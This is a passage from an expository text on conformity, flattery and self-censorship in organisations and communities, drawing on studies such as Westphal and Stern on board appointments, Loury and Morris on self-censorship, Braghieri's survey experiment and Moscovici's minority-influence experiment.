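Gordon also found that the effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it seemed, and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker. Researchers disagree about what happens when the target sees through the tactic. The psychologist Edward Jones, whose 1964 book founded this field, thought people enjoy flattery even when it does not fool them, because it shows they are important enough to court. Westphal and Stern used his argument in 2006 to explain why ingratiation might work on a chief executive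 who recognises it.

Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) describes later research by Stern and Westphal, which found that flattery and agreement helped people win board seats only if the target did not realise they wanted a favour. The researchers had interviewed 42 managers and chief executives and identified tactics that hide this motive. One is to argue for a while before giving in, much as Schachter's "slider" did in the club experiment. Others are to phrase a compliment as a request for advice, or to praise the boss to her friends and let them pass it on.

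The experiment in Lyon suggests how both views could be partly right. Managers there knew that any worker might have changed his opinion, but they never caught one doing it. Their general suspicion reduced the reward for agreement but didn't eliminate it. Catching a particular person is stronger evidence of insincerity, so it could well reduce the reward further. Jones's argument may apply better to open deference, which a powerful person can take as a sign of respect, than to an opinion she relies on and later finds to be fake.

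### Who gets recommended for the board

Large companies have outside directors, who are supposed to supervise management on behalf of shareholders. Many are senior managers at other firms, and chief executives often recommend candidates. Westphal and Stern therefore asked whether managers who ingratiated themselves with their own chief executive were more likely to get seats on other companies' boards.

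Kellogg Insight's *Ingratiating Behavior Provides Alternative Path to the Boardroom* (2008) summarises the study. Westphal and Stern chose 350 companies at random from the Forbes 500, a list of large American firms, and surveyed more than a thousand of their managers about how they behaved towards the chief executive. They also asked the chief executives about each manager. Two years later, they asked directors on nominating committees which chief executives had recommended someone for a board seat and whom they had recommended.

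Ingratiation predicted appointments better than any other factor in the study. A manager was 64% more likely to be appointed to a board on which the chief executive already sat if, over twelve months, the manager challenged him on strategy one time fewer than a colleague did, complimented his insight two more times and did him one personal favour. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a chance of about 8% rather than 5%. The figure also combines three kinds of behaviour, so it does not show how much agreement alone would help.

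This evidence is observational, so other explanations are possible. A manager who gets on well with the chief executive may compliment him more and have fewer reasons to challenge him. He may recommend her because they are friends or because she is good at her job. People may also misremember or play down how often they flatter. Westphal and Stern reduced these problems by questioning managers, chief executives and nominating directors separately, and by measuring ingratiation before the appointments. But a good relationship that predated the first survey could still explain both the compliments and the recommendation.

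Even if deference did cause the appointments, liking may not have been the reason. Westphal and Stern cite earlier research by Westphal and Khanna, which found that after directors helped to limit a chief executive's control, other directors invited them to fewer informal meetings and asked for their advice less often. A chief executive who knows that directors are treated this way could decide that a manager who rarely challenges him is likely to fit in, and recommend her for that reason. Her agreement would be useful evidence of how she will behave on a board, whether or not he enjoys it.

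Westphal and Stern found that ingratiation mattered even more for women and ethnic minority managers, who had to do more of it for the same chance of a board seat. White men without elite backgrounds also benefited. The researchers argue that this helps explain why boards kept deferring to chief executives as they became more diverse. The newcomers, who might have brought more independent views, had often won their seats by being especially deferential.

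### What it costs the person in charge

The manager in the numerical example lost accuracy because she could not tell how much of her own opinion she was hearing back. A chief executive who does not realise that people are adjusting their stated views to match his or her own may lose more. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied American chief executives by surveying them, their top managers and their directors from 2001 to 2007. They counted flattery and opinion conformity as ingratiation, but not favours, so their results are more informative about agreement than those of the study of board seats.

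Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident, meaning they rated their own judgement and leadership more highly than their colleagues did. They were also less likely to change strategy when the company was doing badly. Park and colleagues found signs that poor performance then lasted longer, which may have made the board more likely to dismiss the chief executive.

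Prominent chief executives attracted the most flattery, since their recommendations are worth more. They could therefore lose their position partly because of the flattery it attracted. By then, their flatterers might already have obtained a board seat elsewhere, while shareholders bore much of the loss.

As with the board appointments, the direction of cause is uncertain. An overconfident chief executive may teach his colleagues to flatter and agree with him by welcoming praise and reacting badly to criticism. Flattery and overconfidence could also reinforce each other, and surveys of this kind cannot easily separate these possibilities.

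Leaders who reward flattery also risk losing observers' respect. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies, with a total of 4,612 participants, on how observers judge such leaders. When a leader did a favour for a flatterer, observers often concluded that the leader had believed the flattery. They saw the leader as naive and less competent, felt less committed to the leader, and thought the organisation less fair.

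Leaders whom observers did not know well could come across as warmer for doing someone a favour, because favours look generous. Established leaders did not get this benefit, perhaps because people who knew them thought more about who had missed out.

Rogers and colleagues suggest that leaders reward flatterers partly because they enjoy being complimented. Observers, who don't get that pleasure, notice the motive more easily and assume that a sensible leader would too. A leader who sees through the flattery but grants the favour anyway may therefore still look naive.

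These studies were about praise, and agreement is harder to recognize as an attempt to win favor. When an employee calls his manager brilliant in front of the team, his motive is fairly obvious. If he says her sales forecast sounds right, he may believe it, and his colleagues can't easily tell whether he does. Leaders who reward agreement may therefore lose less respect than those who reward compliments, and so have less reason to stop.

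## Why people hide their opinions and how silence misleads others

Self-censorship means withholding an opinion because of how others may react. An employee who thinks his manager's forecast is wrong may keep quiet so that she doesn't think less of him, though he won't earn the goodwill that agreeing might have brought. Self-censorship is harder to study than agreement because people who say nothing give researchers no answer to compare with the facts. It can also mislead the people who keep quiet, since each of them may take the others' silence for agreement.

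### How an opinion becomes evidence about the person

People who hear a political argument often ask, with good reason, what sort of person would make it. They can't check most of the claims, and they want to know whether the speaker shares their aims. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, a 1994 paper by the economist Glenn Loury, explains how this habit can silence even people who do share those aims. Suppose a community shuns anyone who says certain things, and the members most loyal to its values are generally also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. Loyal members then have more to lose by saying those things than disloyal members do. So when someone says them, listeners can reasonably infer that he is less likely to be loyal, even if what he said is true.

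How strongly listeners should infer a bad motive from a statement depends on who else is making it. Suppose 10% of a community have a motive that everyone else condemns, such as contempt for an ethnic group, and all of that 10% say S, a claim about some policy. Another 27% of the community believe S for innocent reasons. If they all say so, the probability that any one speaker has the condemned motive is 10/37, or about 27%. But if two thirds of the innocent believers stay silent to avoid suspicion, only 9% of the community still say S innocently, and the probability rises to 10/19, or about 53%.

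| Innocent believers who fall silent | Probability that a speaker has the condemned motive |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One third | 36% |
| Two thirds | 53% |
| Nine in ten | 79% |
| All | 100% |

Each person who falls silent increases the penalty for those who still speak, even though nobody has changed their mind about S and the listeners are reasoning correctly throughout.

This process can stop before all the innocent believers fall silent. Suppose each one speaks only while the probability in the table is below a personal limit, and that these limits are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. When everyone speaks, the most cautious 12% drop out. This raises the probability to 30%, so a few more drop out, but the process settles with 81% of the innocent believers still speaking. If the limits instead run from 20% to 60%, the first 18% drop out and the probability rises to 31%. Each withdrawal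 then causes enough others that eventually no innocent believer speaks.

Even the more tolerant community could get stuck in silence if it started there. When no innocent believer speaks, anyone who says S has the condemned motive, and nobody's limit is high enough to go first. In *Acceptable Discourse*, Golman (2021) also finds that the same conditions can support several stable norms, with more or less conformity, so two communities with identical private opinions could differ greatly in how freely people talk. In Golman's model, listeners may also attribute an unpopular opinion to the speaker's beliefs about the facts instead of bad values, which makes the opinion safer to express.

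Loury compares moderates who withdraw from public debate to good coins that people hoard while spending bad ones. Moderates keep quiet to avoid being mistaken for zealots, so public debate can be more polarised than private opinion. Three decades later, in the lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (2026), Loury added that audiences who hear few dissenters wrongly infer a consensus. Potential dissenters see the same apparent consensus and expect to be ignored or punished if they speak.

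One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The apartheid government was the most visible opponent arguing that sanctions would hurt black South Africans. A university president who voiced the same worry would have sounded like its ally, and few raised it openly. But Loury does not measure how many had such doubts, and some may simply have wanted to avoid protests on campus.

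Another of Loury's cases shows that people can punish a statement without suspecting the speaker of bad views. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech to mark fifty years since Kristallnacht, the Nazi attack on German Jews and their property. He described in a matter-of-fact tone why so many Germans had admired Hitler. The outcry forced him to resign, even though his listeners knew him as a lifelong opponent of Nazism and a friend of Israel. Loury concedes that the case does not quite fit his theory, and suggests that some people thought they had to punish Jenninger so that real neo-Nazis would not feel free to talk the same way.

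### An honest adviser with a reason to lie

In Loury's account, loyal members fear exclusion. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that even someone who doesn't mind what people think of her may hide the truth so that they will listen to her next time. He imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to fight racism. A racist adviser would also recommend scrapping it, so if she gives her real opinion, the policy maker may take her for a racist and discount her later advice.

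In an example with invented numbers, the policy maker at first thinks that keeping and scrapping the policy are equally likely to be right. The adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time, and the policy maker thinks there is a 90% chance that she shares his aims. He expects her to report her evidence truthfully if she does, and to say "scrap" whatever the evidence if she is biased. After she gives her advice, events show whether she was right, and he revises his opinion of her.

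| Her advice | Events show that it was | His trust in her afterwards | His confidence if she says "scrap" about the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Right or wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Scrap | Right | 88% | 73% |
| Scrap | Wrong | 64% | 64% |

An unbiased adviser loses trust by saying "scrap", even when she turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would have said the same. Saying "keep" proves she is unbiased, even if the advice was bad. So if the next decision matters much more to her than this one, she has a reason to say "keep" even when her evidence favors "scrap".

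The policy maker can work this out too. Once he expects an honest adviser to say "keep" regardless of what she knows, he learns little from hearing it. A biased adviser would also do better to say "keep" more often, since "scrap" now damages her reputation more. Morris shows that if the honest adviser cares enough about not seeming biased, neither adviser's advice conveys any information, and the policy maker can't tell them apart.

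This resembles Prendergast's worker, who adjusts his report towards his manager's opinion, but here both people want the same decision and no bonus is involved. Morris does not conclude that concern for reputation is harmful overall, because it also makes biased advisers less biased and helps the policy maker find out whom he can trust. Either benefit could outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on how common biased advisers are and how much each decision matters.

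### What students say in public

Listeners who know that people adjust their opinions in public may correct for it, as experienced readers of recommendation letters do when they treat mild praise as a warning. Suppose everyone adds 2 points to their real opinion when rating something publicly on a scale from 0 to 10. A listener who hears a 7 can subtract 2 to get the real opinion, 5. But if only half of the speakers add 2 points, a 7 could mean either 5 or 7.

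Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured how much people change their answers when others might see them and how much information is lost as a result. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated how much they agreed with statements about trigger warnings, preferred pronouns, reparations for slavery and other sensitive topics. He promised a randomly chosen group complete anonymity and hinted to the rest that other students might see their answers and names.

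Public answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus, a noticeable but fairly modest shift. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, whose private opinions were already nearer to the acceptable end. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. Students also wrote about whether it is acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. In public they were more likely to defend the disruption and less likely to mention free speech.

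Because nobody can observe students' real opinions, Braghieri tested how well their answers predicted other things about them, such as their demographic characteristics and how they behaved when money was at stake. He found that mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, was 25% to 50% lower for public answers. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, gives a loss of 30% to 50% for the later published article, which also covers students at San Diego.

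This loss would remain even if a listener understood perfectly how students shade their answers. In an appendix to the published article, Braghieri describes two ways it can happen. People with different opinions may all retreat to the same approved statement, which he calls pooling. Or some people may shade their opinions while others don't, as in the example of the ambiguous 7, which he calls scrambling. Scrambling can destroy information even when public answers look as varied as private ones, though people usually associate conformity with pooling.

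The percentages describe a loss relative to private answers, which may have predicted the students' characteristics only weakly. The threat of exposure was also only a hint in a survey. The loss could be larger in a seminar, where a student has a real audience, or smaller, because she can also explain what she means.

Braghieri then paid other students for accurately predicting his results. They guessed the average shift quite well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on political ideology. The most common guess, that it would be larger among white and male students, was wrong. They also greatly overestimated how much agreeing with certain statements in public revealed about a speaker's politics. In the example of S, this would be like assigning a speaker a 53% chance of having the condemned motive when the right figure was 27%. Such overestimates would give people good reason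 to keep quiet even if hardly anyone else was doing so. According to Orlando, when the published experiment did not draw students' attention to social image, they tended to take public answers as sincere.

Other evidence suggests that listeners can correct for social pressure. *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* reports two online discussion experiments in which observers tried to infer the private opinions of a group of possible speakers. Observers were most accurate when social rewards and penalties were strongest, although the researchers had expected strong pressure to mislead them. Observers corrected for self-censorship and the wish to look good better than for other distortions. Perhaps people correct for pressure when it is obvious but overlook it when it is mild, as it may have been in Braghieri's survey.

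### One person who might have started a protest

Under social pressure, a person may go beyond silence and state a preference she does not hold, such as support for a policy she opposes. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can keep an unpopular policy or government in place for years and then end suddenly.

A threshold model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how open objection can spread through a group that seemed to agree. Suppose ten employees have told their boss that they support a new rule on working hours, though all ten privately oppose it. Each will object openly once enough colleagues have done so. The boldest will object alone, the next needs to see one objector, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. When the boldest objects, the second does too, then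 the third, until all ten have objected.

Now suppose that the second employee is slightly more cautious and needs to see two objectors instead of one.

| Objectors each employee needs to see first | Employees who end up objecting |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

The boldest employee still objects, but the others stay silent because each needs to see at least two people object first. The boss concludes that he has one troublemaker and nine contented staff. In both cases, all ten employees would have voted against the rule in a secret ballot.

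Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why almost nobody foresaw the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989. People could not know how many of their neighbours were only pretending to support the regime, let alone how many others would have to protest before each of those neighbours joined in. Unlike an information cascade, the false consensus does not require anyone to be wrong about the policy itself. The ten employees already know that they dislike the rule, so more evidence against it would change nothing, and they would instead need to learn what their colleagues think of it.

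The example is unusually fragile because each employee needs exactly one more person to have joined than the employee before. With twenty employees, two at each level from 0 to 9, one employee could become more cautious and the protest would still spread to everyone. Thresholds are also hard to observe beforehand, and after a revolution one can always say that they must have been low enough. The model is therefore better at explaining why revolutions surprise people than at predicting them.

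Kuran also thought that long periods of pretence change what people privately believe. If nobody voices an objection, younger people may never hear one or think of one themselves. Golman likewise allows that norms of expression can alter private opinions, through persuasion and people's wish to believe what is comfortable. A secret ballot held after twenty years might therefore show real support for a rule that everyone once only pretended to like.

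### Mistaking what others think

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students at Princeton University how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Most students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, so as a group they overestimated how comfortable their peers were. They had all seen one another drinking and joking about it, but each knew only about their own discomfort.

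Some of the gap may have come from students wanting to appear more sensible than their peers in front of a researcher. But their mistake also seems to have affected what they thought. Over a semester, male students moved their own attitudes towards the imagined norm, which few people actually held, while female students did not.

If people conform to a norm because they misjudge what others think, telling them what others actually think should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before taking a job. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, fewer than 15% of Saudi women over 15 were in the labour market in 2017.

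The researchers recruited 500 married men and asked whether they thought women should be free to work outside the home. The vast majority did, but they substantially underestimated how many men like them agreed. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the true level of support, and let all the men sign up their wives for a job-matching service. Signing up had a cost, so it was better evidence than a polite answer to a survey.

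Men who had learned the truth were more willing to sign up. The 2018 working paper by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott reports that four months later, these men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment, the researchers worked with a local company that was recruiting women. Women who were told about men's actual support became more willing to choose a job outside the home over one they could do at home.

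Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, the correction very probably caused the difference. It is less clear why it worked. The men may have worried less about disapproval, or they may have reasoned that so many others could not be wrong about women working. Deutsch and Gerard would have called the first normative influence and the second informational influence. Applying for a job also does not mean getting one, and the experiment does not show what would happen if everyone learned the truth at once. People might then change faster, since each would know that the others knew.

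A later survey, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh similar questions. The students also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was very different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People can support women's freedom to work without thinking that a mother's job is good for her children, so a campaign that corrected one belief could leave another obstacle in place.

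### Enforcing a norm one does not believe in

When group members punish a dissenter, as in Schachter's clubs, an onlooker will probably assume that they reject his opinion. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that some of the punishers may secretly share it. Someone who has conformed under pressure has reason to worry that others will notice she is insincere. By criticising a dissenter, she can suggest that she conformed out of conviction.

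In two experiments, one with a wine tasting and one with judgements of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group's verdict because of social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. In a further study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic really believed in the norm. If people usually react that way, this false enforcement makes the norm look more popular than it is and makes dissent riskier for everyone who would like to abandon it.

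Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) built a computer model of a norm that a few fanatics support and most people oppose. They named the problem after the emperor whose subjects admire his invisible clothes for fear of looking stupid, and they open with Arthur Miller's observation that people accused of witchcraft best proved the sincerity of their confession by naming others. In the model, the norm did not take over when everyone could see everyone else, because the fanatics were obviously few, but it could when people saw only their neighbours. A few fanatics can look like a majority on one street, and once their neighbours start to comply with the norm and enforce it, people on the next street see a majority too.

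But observers do not always believe an enforcer. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) point out that people are often quick to suspect that someone who condemns others is hiding something. A person who goes out of her way to condemn a deviant attracts more suspicion than one who is asked for her opinion of him, especially when listeners know that people in her position have reason to fake commitment. So false enforcement probably works best when a chair asks everyone in turn what they think of the dissenter, since declining to criticise him would then be conspicuous.

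### Does silence spiral?

In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who feel outnumbered say less because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent. She called this the spiral of silence. It closely resembles the example of S, except that people fear standing alone, whether or not listeners would suspect them of a bad motive.

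Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) and found, as expected, that people are more willing to express a political opinion when they think it has more support. But the relationship was weak. The average correlation was only about 0.1, so perceived support would account for about 1% of the differences in how willing people are to speak.

A weak average effect can still matter, because it could build up over months if each person who withdraws discourages a few more, much as one dropout led to others in the less tolerant community. Most of the research does not test this. A one-time survey can show only that people who feel outnumbered say less. It can't show whether their silence caused anyone else's, or whether feeling outnumbered came before the silence, since people who talk freely may find out that more of their acquaintances agree with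 them.

In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes came closer to testing the theory by asking the same people about unemployment three times. Changes in their perception of the climate of opinion were associated with changes in their willingness to speak, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than a single survey, but something else, such as a news event, could have changed both. The study also concerns individuals, whereas the theory is about the public debate as a whole.

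The evidence supports a small tendency to keep quiet when outnumbered. It gives much less support to the claim that this silence regularly leads more people to withdraw until one side is no longer heard. One possible reason, suggested by the arithmetic of S, is that withdrawals escalate only when many people have similar and fairly low limits. In most groups, some people do not care what others think of them, and they keep voicing the minority opinion.

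### What people say about their own silence

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers Romm and Waldman held 1,452 confidential interviews with undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. The College Fix's *88 percent of students pretend to have progressive views* reports that 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. According to Mind Matters' *No wonder students “pretend to have” progressive views*, the researchers had not yet formally published the work, so the figure still needs proper scrutiny.

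The interviewers asked whether students had ever pretended, so someone who once nodded along in a seminar counts toward the 88% just as much as someone who pretends every day. That may be why the figure seems hard to reconcile with Braghieri's modest shift of 0.24 standard deviations. The question also mentioned only progressive views, so the answers don't show how many of the same students exaggerate their conservatism at home. And students at two selective universities are not typical of young Americans.

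People also report their own conformity inaccurately. Asch's participants underestimated how often they had gone against their own judgement, even minutes afterwards. A student who has since changed her mind could overestimate her conformity, because she may remember an opinion she sincerely held as one she only pretended to hold. She may also adjust her answer to suit the interviewer, as people do with sensitive questions.

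Even an accurate answer would not show whether the student was right to expect a bad reaction, or whether her listeners lost anything by not hearing her. A rise in such figures over the years could mean that people face more pressure, have become more aware of it, or hold more opinions they would rather not share. An experiment that randomly assigns people to speak in public or in private, as Braghieri's did, better measures the effect of an audience, though only for the questions and people in the experiment.

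### When holding back is reasonable

Nobody says everything they think, and most people would not want their colleagues to. *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy* traces self-censorship among academics partly to civility, which liberal universities value alongside vigorous argument, and finds that self-censorship has both good and bad effects on debate. The paper uses Adam Smith's idea of self-command to guide when scholars should speak and when they should stay silent.

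A person may also keep quiet because she doubts her own opinion. A manager who has glanced at one market test may reasonably listen first if her colleagues have studied the market for years. She is deferring to their knowledge, but an observer could mistake her silence for fear. People can also misjudge their own reasons, since someone who is afraid to speak can easily tell herself that she doesn't know enough.

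*Dilemmas of Political Correctness* describes norms that restrict speech as attempts to spare vulnerable groups from insult and loss of self-esteem, but warns that by filtering public discussion they may defeat their supporters' own aims. For example, if nobody dares say that a programme for a disadvantaged group isn't working, the group may be stuck with it. Loury makes a similar point about racial inequality in the United States. He thinks speakers keep repeating safe explanations and avoid others that might also be needed.

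*Self censorship for democrats* calls self-censorship an "ordinary vice" of democratic societies and argues that people should tolerate some of it for the sake of the same democratic values that critics think it threatens. Citizens who are free to judge what others say will sometimes judge harshly, and a speaker who anticipates their reaction is in a different position from one who fears the police. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish social pressure altogether. It is less persuasive when silence keeps a group from learning something it needs to know, as in Morris's example, where the policy maker himself would have wanted to hear the truth.

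Morris distinguishes between speakers changing their wording and their message disappearing. When speakers choose different words to avoid giving offence and listeners still understand them, little is lost. This is a large part of what people call tact. The harm comes when listeners no longer learn what the speaker thinks. For example, a manager who thinks a forecast is too high might say she would like to look again at the customer numbers. She has been tactful if everyone understands her doubt, but she has misled them if they come away believing that she supports the forecast.

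Groups can also make it less risky to speak plainly. Loury suggests anonymity, structured debate and fair procedures for people accused of saying something unacceptable. He would also like universities, government agencies and news organisations to set up units that study the causes of racial disparities, make no policy recommendations, and publish under the institution's name. Individual researchers would then face less suspicion, although the public could come to distrust the institution instead.

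## When independent judgement is rewarded

Anonymity and fair procedures make it easier to disagree. An organisation can also change what people earn by agreeing. The economists Angela Hung and Charles Plott tested this by running the same cascade experiment under three payment rules.

### Three ways to pay for a vote

Hung and Plott used Anderson and Holt's set-up, in which people with private clues take turns announcing which of two possibilities they think is true. Under the first rule, participants earned money if their own choice was right, and information cascades formed as before. Under the second rule, participants earned money if the majority's choice was right, and cascades became much rarer. Under the third rule, participants earned more for matching the majority than for being right, and cascades were again common. Hung and Plott designed this rule to resemble proceedings in which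 people have a reason to match their reports to other people's.

The example of managers voting on a new product shows why the second rule changes the best vote. Suppose five managers each have a market test that is right two times in three. Ann and Bob have voted yes, and Carol's test is unfavourable. If she is paid only for her own accuracy, she should vote yes, as before.

Now suppose that they all earn money if the majority is right, and that the others vote according to their own tests. Ann's and Bob's votes then reveal two favourable tests, so after allowing for her own, Carol puts the odds of success at 2 to 1. If she votes yes, the vote is settled, and the majority will be right two times in three. If she votes no, Dan and Erin will decide. When the product is going to succeed, at least one of them will vote yes 8/9 of the time. When it is going to fail, both will vote no 4/9 of the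 time. The majority is therefore right with probability

2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 20/27

or 74%. Carol should vote no even though she thinks the product will probably succeed, because the group gains more from her evidence than from her conclusion.

If matching the majority pays more than being right, and everyone expects the others to follow the first vote, Bob and everyone after him should copy Ann, who votes first, whatever their own tests show. Ann is sure to match the majority however she votes, so she can use her own test to try to earn the smaller payment for being right.

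| What earns the managers money | Carol's vote after two yes votes and an unfavourable test | How often the majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Being right themselves | Yes | 71% |
| The majority being right | No | 79% |
| Mainly matching the majority | Yes | 67% |

If everyone expected a yes from the start, perhaps because the chair favours the product, even Ann would ignore her test, and the vote's accuracy would fall further, to 50%.

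The drop in cascades shows that majority pay works, but not that Hung and Plott's participants understood why. They may have followed their own clues for other reasons. Once three of five people have voted the same way, the others can't change the result, so they can follow their own clue without losing money. People also tend to trust their own evidence too much, and under majority pay they are no longer penalised for it.

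A shared reward had the opposite effect on Deutsch and Gerard's participants, who made about twice as many errors when their group could win theatre tickets. This may be because the tickets went to the groups with the fewest individual errors, so anyone who dissented and was wrong hurt the whole group. When pay depends on the majority's vote, one wrong vote does no harm unless it changes the outcome. Voting also keeps a lone dissenter from holding up the group. *Conformity and Deviance* explains that a group that requires consensus can't act until every member accepts the proposal, whereas a group that votes only needs its members to accept the voting procedure.

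The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), a blog post, considers paying everyone solely for the accuracy of the last person to guess. Everyone else should then report their own evidence so that the last person can combine it. But this quickly stops working if people are also paid for being right themselves. By voting no, Carol raises the group's chance of being right by 2/27 but cuts her own by 1/3. If her pay depends on both, she should copy the others unless her own accuracy counts for less than 2/11 (about 18%) of it. Most bonus schemes probably give individual results far more weight than that.

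Pay can also make people disagree too much. Suppose five managers vote, and those who turn out to be right split a prize equally. Four have voted yes, and the last manager thinks there is a 75% chance that they are right. If she also votes yes, she can expect 75% of a fifth of the prize, or 15%. If she votes no, she has a 25% chance of winning all of it, so she does better by voting against her own opinion.

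Something similar may happen among economic forecasters, whose employers gain publicity when their forecaster is right and others are wrong. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled this incentive and compared the model with twenty years of published forecasts. The forecasters whose pay probably depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. The researchers inferred these incentives from the type of firm, so other differences between firms could explain part of the pattern.

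### When more depends on the answer

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that whether paying people for their own accuracy makes them think for themselves depends on how hard the question is. Participants saw a picture of a person and then tried to pick that person out of a line-up, after confederates had chosen someone else. In the hard version, the pictures appeared only briefly. Some participants believed they were trying out a new task. Others heard that the police and courts would use the test, and that the most accurate people would win $20.

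| Answers that followed the confederates | Less at stake | More at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Easy judgements | 33% | 16% |
| Hard judgements | 35% | 51% |

When little was at stake, participants followed the confederates about equally often on easy and hard judgements, although the confederates' answers should have been more useful on the hard ones. Difficulty affected how often participants followed them only when more was at stake.

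Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose a participant treats agreement between two confederates as evidence worth odds of 16 to 1 in favour of their answer. On an easy judgement, a glance might give her odds of 9 to 1 in favour of her own choice, so she should yield. A careful look might raise those odds to 99 to 1, and then she should stand firm. On a hard judgement, she may never get beyond 2 to 1 however closely she looks. Thinking harder then makes her more likely to realise that the others' agreement is the best evidence she has.

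The cost formula for the manager's forecast cannot produce this reversal by itself, because a higher cost of error always moves her statement towards her private estimate. Higher stakes can increase conformity only if her private estimate moves towards the group's, which is informational influence. Participants might also have feared looking foolish on an important test, but that fear should have made them yield more on the easy judgements too, unless their greater certainty about those judgements outweighed it.

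Franzen and Mader's payment of a franc per correct answer fits the same pattern, since it reduced errors on a fairly easy task. Baron and colleagues had the confederates answer wrongly, so yielding on the hard judgements made participants less accurate. Yielding to honest companions could well have made them more accurate, but the participants' agreement would still have added little to what the group knew. An employer who raises the bonus for accuracy on a hard question may therefore get more accurate answers from individuals, but fewer that are independent.

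### Earning the right to disagree

Groups let some members disagree more freely than others. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, compared this freedom to a bank balance. A member's idiosyncrasy credit is the good impressions they have built up, and the more they have, the further they can depart from the group's expectations before it penalises them. People gain credit by being good at the group's work, and also through unrelated advantages such as high standing elsewhere or being good company. They lose it when they behave unconventionally, and if they run out, the group no longer regards them as members.

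People have a separate balance of credit with each group they belong to. Hollander's examples include a fraternity member who grows a beard, which in 1958 could be disastrous for one student and hardly matter for another. He also thought a respected member would lose less credit than a marginal member for the same offence. So a manager who has been right for years can say a forecast is too high and lose little credit, while a new colleague might use up most of hers by saying the same thing.

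Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credit suggests a strategy of agreeing early and disagreeing later. But Hollander measured credit by how much nonconformity a group tolerates, so by definition, people with more credit can deviate more. The theory becomes testable only when it predicts which earlier behaviour earns this tolerance.

In a 1960 experiment, Hollander placed a confederate in groups of engineering students. The confederate was nearly always right, but he broke the groups' agreed procedures at different stages, for example by speaking out of turn. He had more influence if he had followed the rules at first. But when Ralph Wahrman and Meredith Pugh repeated the experiment in 1972, a competent confederate had more influence the earlier he broke the rules, although the groups liked him less. In 1981, Cecilia Ridgeway also found that nonconformity could increase influence, and suggested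 that it draws attention to a person's contributions.

These results leave Hollander's advice about timing in doubt. They also suggest that influence and popularity can diverge, so a dissenter's best approach depends on which she wants. Objecting at once may help a manager who needs her colleagues to rethink a forecast, but it may not help one who wants them to choose her for a committee.

High status doesn't always protect people who deviate. Wahrman's doctoral thesis, *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, tried to explain why groups sometimes let high-status members break norms with little penalty and at other times punish them more severely than anyone else. One likely reason is that groups expect different things of different people. Hollander pointed out that the same act can be conforming for one member and nonconforming for another. If a group expects its leader to propose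 changes, a leader who always goes along with everyone will disappoint it. A group may also be less forgiving of carelessness with money in its treasurer than in other members.

### A minority that does not give way

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that theories like Hollander's make influence depend on status or earlier conformity. He thought people with neither could change a majority's mind by sticking to their position. In 1969, he, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this on groups of six women, two of whom were confederates. Each group looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and each woman named the colour aloud.

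| Confederates | Participants' answers that were "green" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| Said "green" on 24 of the 36 slides | 1.25% |
| Said "green" on all 36 slides | 8.4% |

About a third of the participants who heard "green" every time said it at least once themselves. The confederates therefore had a real effect, and nearly all of it depended on their consistency. But even a consistent minority leaves most people's public answers unchanged. The effect was small compared with Asch's 36.8%, though the two experiments used different tasks and can't be compared exactly.

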